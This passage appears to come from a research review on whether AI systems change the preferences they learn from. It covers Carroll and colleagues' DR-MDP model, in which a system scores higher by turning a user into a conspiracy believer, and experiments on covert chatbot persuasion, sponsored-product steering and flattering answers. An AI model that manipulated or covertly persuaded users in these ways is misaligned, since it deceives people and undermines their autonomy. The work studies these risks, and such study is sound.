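Both mistakes occur in practice. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes deployed memory systems as biased towards keeping old entries. Li, Paranjape and colleagues tested the opposite approach by giving models only the ten most recent turns of the conversation. The accuracy of the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.8%. The latest mention of a preference may also not be an endorsement of it. In *When Context Changes* (2026), users referred back to a preference they had explicitly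 given up. When that remark was moved closer to the question, a small Qwen model returned the old preference 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never returned it.

The best rule depends on how common real change is. If one user in 20 has changed, counting all 25 remarks gives 5% of users the wrong setting, slightly fewer than the 6% who get it when only the last five count. If one in ten has changed, counting all 25 is wrong for 10%. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common change is, based on records of what people engaged with online. Of 1,554 sustained interests, users kept returning to 77%, and 13% were fading. Engagement also depends on what a platform shows people, so some of the fading may not reflect a change in taste.

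An assistant can also combine a short memory with a long one. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) proposes keeping an average of recent behaviour and a slower average of the longer history, and treating a large gap between them as a sign that preferences have changed. A single unusual remark barely moves the slow average, but several in a row open a gap. *TransMem* (2026) instead stores each change as a separate record, so the assistant can tell a current preference from one it replaced. This gave the best overall scores on two tests of personal memory, though only with two Qwen models.

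Asking the user would remove much of the guesswork, but Li, Chen and colleagues point out that repeated questions are a burden. A single reply from the user in the example would also still be misleading a fifth of the time. The assistant could ask only when her last five remarks contradict the longer record. If her preference had not changed, that would happen in about 6% of sets of five remarks.

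## When the AI changes what people want

The defence's fifth premise is that the system does not itself change the human preferences it has learned. The panel studies cannot support this premise because most of the long ones on attitudes and values ended before ChatGPT existed.

A short service life doesn't guarantee that a model won't change what its users want. An AI system's influence depends less on time than on what the system does and how often people use it. Someone who talks to an assistant five times a day will have more than 2,000 conversations with it during a service life of 14 months. If a few conversations are enough to change what she wants, the developer would have to replace the model within days to prevent the change. Otherwise, her preferences would already have changed by the time she used the next model.

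Carroll and colleagues separate preference changes caused by an AI system from those with outside causes, such as the birth of a child. Their baseline is how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, which they call the "natural reward evolution". The system influences her if its behaviour makes her preferences develop differently from this baseline.

By this definition, a system can also influence people by keeping them the same. Suppose a teenager would have grown out of a kind of music, but he keeps liking it because a recommender keeps playing it. A panel study would find that his taste was stable. Stable preferences among users are therefore not enough to establish the fifth premise.

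### A reward that the system can change

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the state of the world changes with certain probabilities, and a reward function scores the result. The system is trained to get the highest total score, and the reward function never changes.

Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

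- a set of states of the world, S
- a set of cognitive states the person can be in, Θ
- a set of actions the system can take, A
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ

The important addition is that an action can change θ, and therefore how the person will judge later actions.

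Their main example is a man called Bob, who starts with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or leave him alone, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob gives being shown conspiracy theories a score of −100, while Bob the believer gives it +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, the totals are as follows.

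| Steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Always leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | +100 | 0 |
| 10 | +800 | 0 |

From the third step on, the system scores better by changing Bob than by doing what he wanted. The original Bob would have objected to every step, even those after he became a believer, but the total includes his objection only once.

### Who does the scoring?

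Developers who assume static preferences train a system to maximise a sum of rewards without specifying which of a person's cognitive states (θ) the rewards come from. But a person is always in some cognitive state when they give a reward, so the training method determines which state is used, even if nobody chose it.

A recommender system trained to maximise clicks over time is scored by what the user clicks on at each moment, which is how the table scores Bob. Training therefore rewards the system for turning users into people who click more. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and cannot go back after changing. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, influencing the person is optimal when the training horizon is long enough.

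In RLHF for language models, annotators judge an answer after reading it. If flattery, an authoritative tone or hidden information won them over, the answer gets the same credit as one they liked for its quality. The flattering GPT-4o update fits this pattern, though there is no sign that it changed what people wanted.

Carroll and colleagues show that trying to avoid the problem by scoring the system only on someone's initial preferences can lead to "reward lock-in". If Bob was already a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the system will keep him a believer and win him back if he loses interest by chance.

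New preference data would not necessarily help. If asked again, Bob the believer will say he wants more conspiracy theories. The new data would be accurate and up to date, but Bob would be endorsing what the system had done to him.

The optimisation horizon, which is how far ahead training counts rewards, also matters. A system that counts only the next step gains nothing from converting Bob, because his first reaction loses it 100 points. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes many steps, but it can leave out later harms. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system with a short horizon will choose it and one with a longer horizon may not.

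A model's training horizon, the span over which training rewards the effects of its outputs, is different from how long people use the model. A model trained on single answers has a horizon of one answer even if people use it for three years, while one trained on long conversations could learn to influence people slowly even if it is retired after six months. Replacing models quickly therefore doesn't remove the incentive to change what people want.

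These are small examples with invented rewards. They show which behaviour would score highest, but a real training run might not find it, and real people's preferences may be much harder to change than Bob's.

### Eight objectives and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could choose instead of leaving the matter open. They test these objectives on a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become a poet, but he would hate the life.

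| Objective | Preferences used for scoring | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Locks people in, and can make Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still push Derek into poetry |
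| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, with a ban on altering how they develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

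ParetoUD is the most cautious. It allows a system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. It allows influence if all the versions agree on it. In Bob's case they don't, so the system has to leave him alone.

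All eight objectives either permit influence that people may not want or prevent the system from doing much. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective avoids both problems, but they point out that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they haven't solved this in theory.

### Altered predictions and sponsored books

Nobody can observe what an individual user would have wanted without the system. A randomised experiment can estimate this for a group, because the control group shows how preferences develop without it. Such experiments have measured changes in behaviour, opinions and moral judgements, and one of these can change without the others.

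In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues studied users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that displayed a predicted rating when users rated a film. The researchers randomly raised some predictions, lowered others and left the rest alone, according to lecture slides from the University of Michigan. Users' ratings moved towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate, though users could also detect systems that manipulated the predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues ran three laboratory experiments for *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013) and also found that displaying a prediction shifted ratings towards it, according to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026).

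This could hide errors from a developer. Suppose a user would have given a film three stars, but the site predicts four and she enters three and a half. The measured error is half a star, although the prediction was off by a full star. An outdated system could therefore look more accurate than it is, because its users' ratings follow its predictions. But the user may not like the film any more than she otherwise would have. The experiment shows that users' ratings changed, which is weaker evidence that their tastes did.

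People can also buy different things without their tastes changing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people in two experiments to choose an e-book using either a traditional search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. Persuasion by chatbots nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. Someone who would enjoy either of two novels can take the sponsored one because a chatbot recommends it, and still have the same taste in fiction. But a developer who treated that choice as preference data would record a liking for the sponsored book.

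### Eight weeks of hidden argument

The most realistic test of whether an assistant can change opinions is in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks.

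One group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fit naturally into the conversation, such as after a question about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation about basic income with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

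Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. That estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-argument group had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics for everyone, but 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Even among people who received the argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden mentions were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared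 with 212 in the open conversation.

People whose earlier chats had offered many openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose chats had offered few, but their opinions did not change more. Weekly surveys also showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to continue using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that pushed users harder would probably influence them more, but would also risk losing customers.

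The experiment tested a model given added instructions to persuade people, not one that had learned during training to influence them because influence scored well. Such a model would not be limited to one policy and might find methods the researchers did not try. The result is still good evidence that an assistant in ordinary use can't easily shift a particular political opinion without anyone noticing.

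### How long persuasion lasts

The 21-point effect was measured immediately after the conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens later. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated the statement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently mainly because they made more factual claims.

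In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who had talked to the AI model gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. The table also includes two shorter follow-ups. One is from an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The other is from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which participants discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it either favourably or in a balanced way.

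| Study | Outcome | Time since conversation | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | View of social media | 3 weeks | 60% (0.101 of 0.168 standard deviations) |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Policy opinions | 5 to 10 months, median 10 | 14% (1.9 of 12.9 points) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | A new decision about donating | About 4.5 months | AI no longer detectably ahead of canvassers |

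The effect of AI persuasion fades quickly at first, but some of it may last. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only a ten-thousandth would be left after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh remained, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points for the remaining effect. Similarly, in the attitude surveys, most changed answers return to a settled baseline and a few don't. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different models and issues.

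One persuasive conversation therefore has a small lasting effect. The effect of hundreds is unknown, because the long follow-up did not test repeated persuasion over months.

Measuring average opinion can also miss part of the effect. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, while attempts to strengthen their views had no effect. Someone could keep the same opinion but hold it less firmly, and so might be more likely to change it later.

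### From opinions to values

There is much less evidence on values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 50 people talked to two chatbots, one neutral and one that tried to change their moral judgements. On an index of movement in the intended direction, their judgements scored 0.087 immediately after the persuasive chatbot and −0.020 after the neutral one. Two weeks later, the scores were 0.158 and 0.030.

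The effect clearly lasted at least two weeks, but it is less clear that it grew. The neutral score rose too, so the gap between the two scores increased only from 0.107 to 0.128. The sample was also small, and scores varied widely.

Despite the study's title, a moral judgement is not quite a value in Schwartz's sense. Someone can judge an act more harshly after hearing a new argument and still rank security, tradition and independence in the same order. To find out whether AI changes values, researchers would have to measure people's whole ranking before and after months of use, and compare the results with those of people who used a different system or none.

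### A small shift among a billion people

One reading of these results is that ordinary use moves settled preferences very little within a model's service life. The covert chatbot barely changed opinions on an issue that Velez and colleagues chose because people were unlikely to hold firm views on it, and most of the effect of open persuasion fades within months. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the outside world. But a one-point shift would be nearly impossible to notice without a control group. Even with 2,566 people in the final comparison, Velez and colleagues could not distinguish a one-point change in support from zero.

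Small shifts could still matter if they share a direction, persist and reach enough people. If a company moved 1% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users to the same side of an issue, 12 million people would change sides. If only a seventh of the shift lasted, that would still be 1.7 million people. Velez and colleagues note that effects of the size they found could matter in a close election.

The covert chatbot's effect was small compared with that of an open conversation but large compared with normal drift. It produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations in eight weeks, which would take about five years at the average rate in Lersch's long panels (0.07 standard deviations in ten years). Even if only a seventh of the shift lasted, it would equal about eight months of ordinary change.

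However, the 12 million probably overstates what such a campaign could achieve. The chatbot argued against each user's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions. In a whole population, those shifts would partly cancel out. A company promoting one side would have fewer people to convert, since many would already agree. It would also have to raise the subject often enough to reach people. Outsiders could catch the company by comparing the chatbot's answers over time.

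People's tastes in AI answers may be easier to change than their political opinions, because every answer exposes them to the assistant's typical length, tone and degree of flattery. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations in the hidden-argument group. The rising standards on Chatbot Arena may be an example of changing tastes, if exposure to better models caused them. No experiment like the one on basic income seems to have tested whether using a chatty or flattering assistant for months makes people prefer such answers. Developers could test this by randomly assigning users different styles and later asking all of them to judge the same pairs of answers.

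The fifth premise therefore holds approximately for political opinions in ordinary use, as far as anyone has measured. It is mostly untested for tastes and values. A company could also make the premise false by starting to train its models on long-term engagement, even if it kept them in service for the same length of time.

### Influence that people would endorse

People sometimes use a system because they want it to influence them. A student wants a tutor to change what she finds interesting, and a patient may want a therapy chatbot to change how he thinks. The structure of a DR-MDP can't distinguish these cases from Bob's. If a system plays opera to someone who hates it at first and comes to love it, the numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, but many people would consider this influence welcome.

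Approval afterwards is not enough to show that influence was acceptable, since Bob the believer approves too. Approval beforehand is better evidence, but people can't always foresee what they will come to appreciate. Whether influence is acceptable also depends on the method. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. But inspection has limits, since participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and felt they had learned just as much from the inaccurate ones.

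*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes an experiment with 400 participants in which a reflective conversation with an AI system made people more intellectually humble. The effect was just as large 14 days later, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Many people would probably endorse this change, and a person could endorse it both before and after it happened, which is the kind of agreement ParetoUD requires.

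Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, reports long-term studies at the UK AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. A developer who measured success by how often people came back would count this as an improvement. Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may favour features that have this effect.

People can seem to be learning from an AI when they aren't. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether items were fake. They did better while a chatbot helped them, and its help was at least as effective in the last week as in the first. But their accuracy without help declined. A user who liked the chatbot because she thought it was teaching her to recognise misinformation would have been mistaken.
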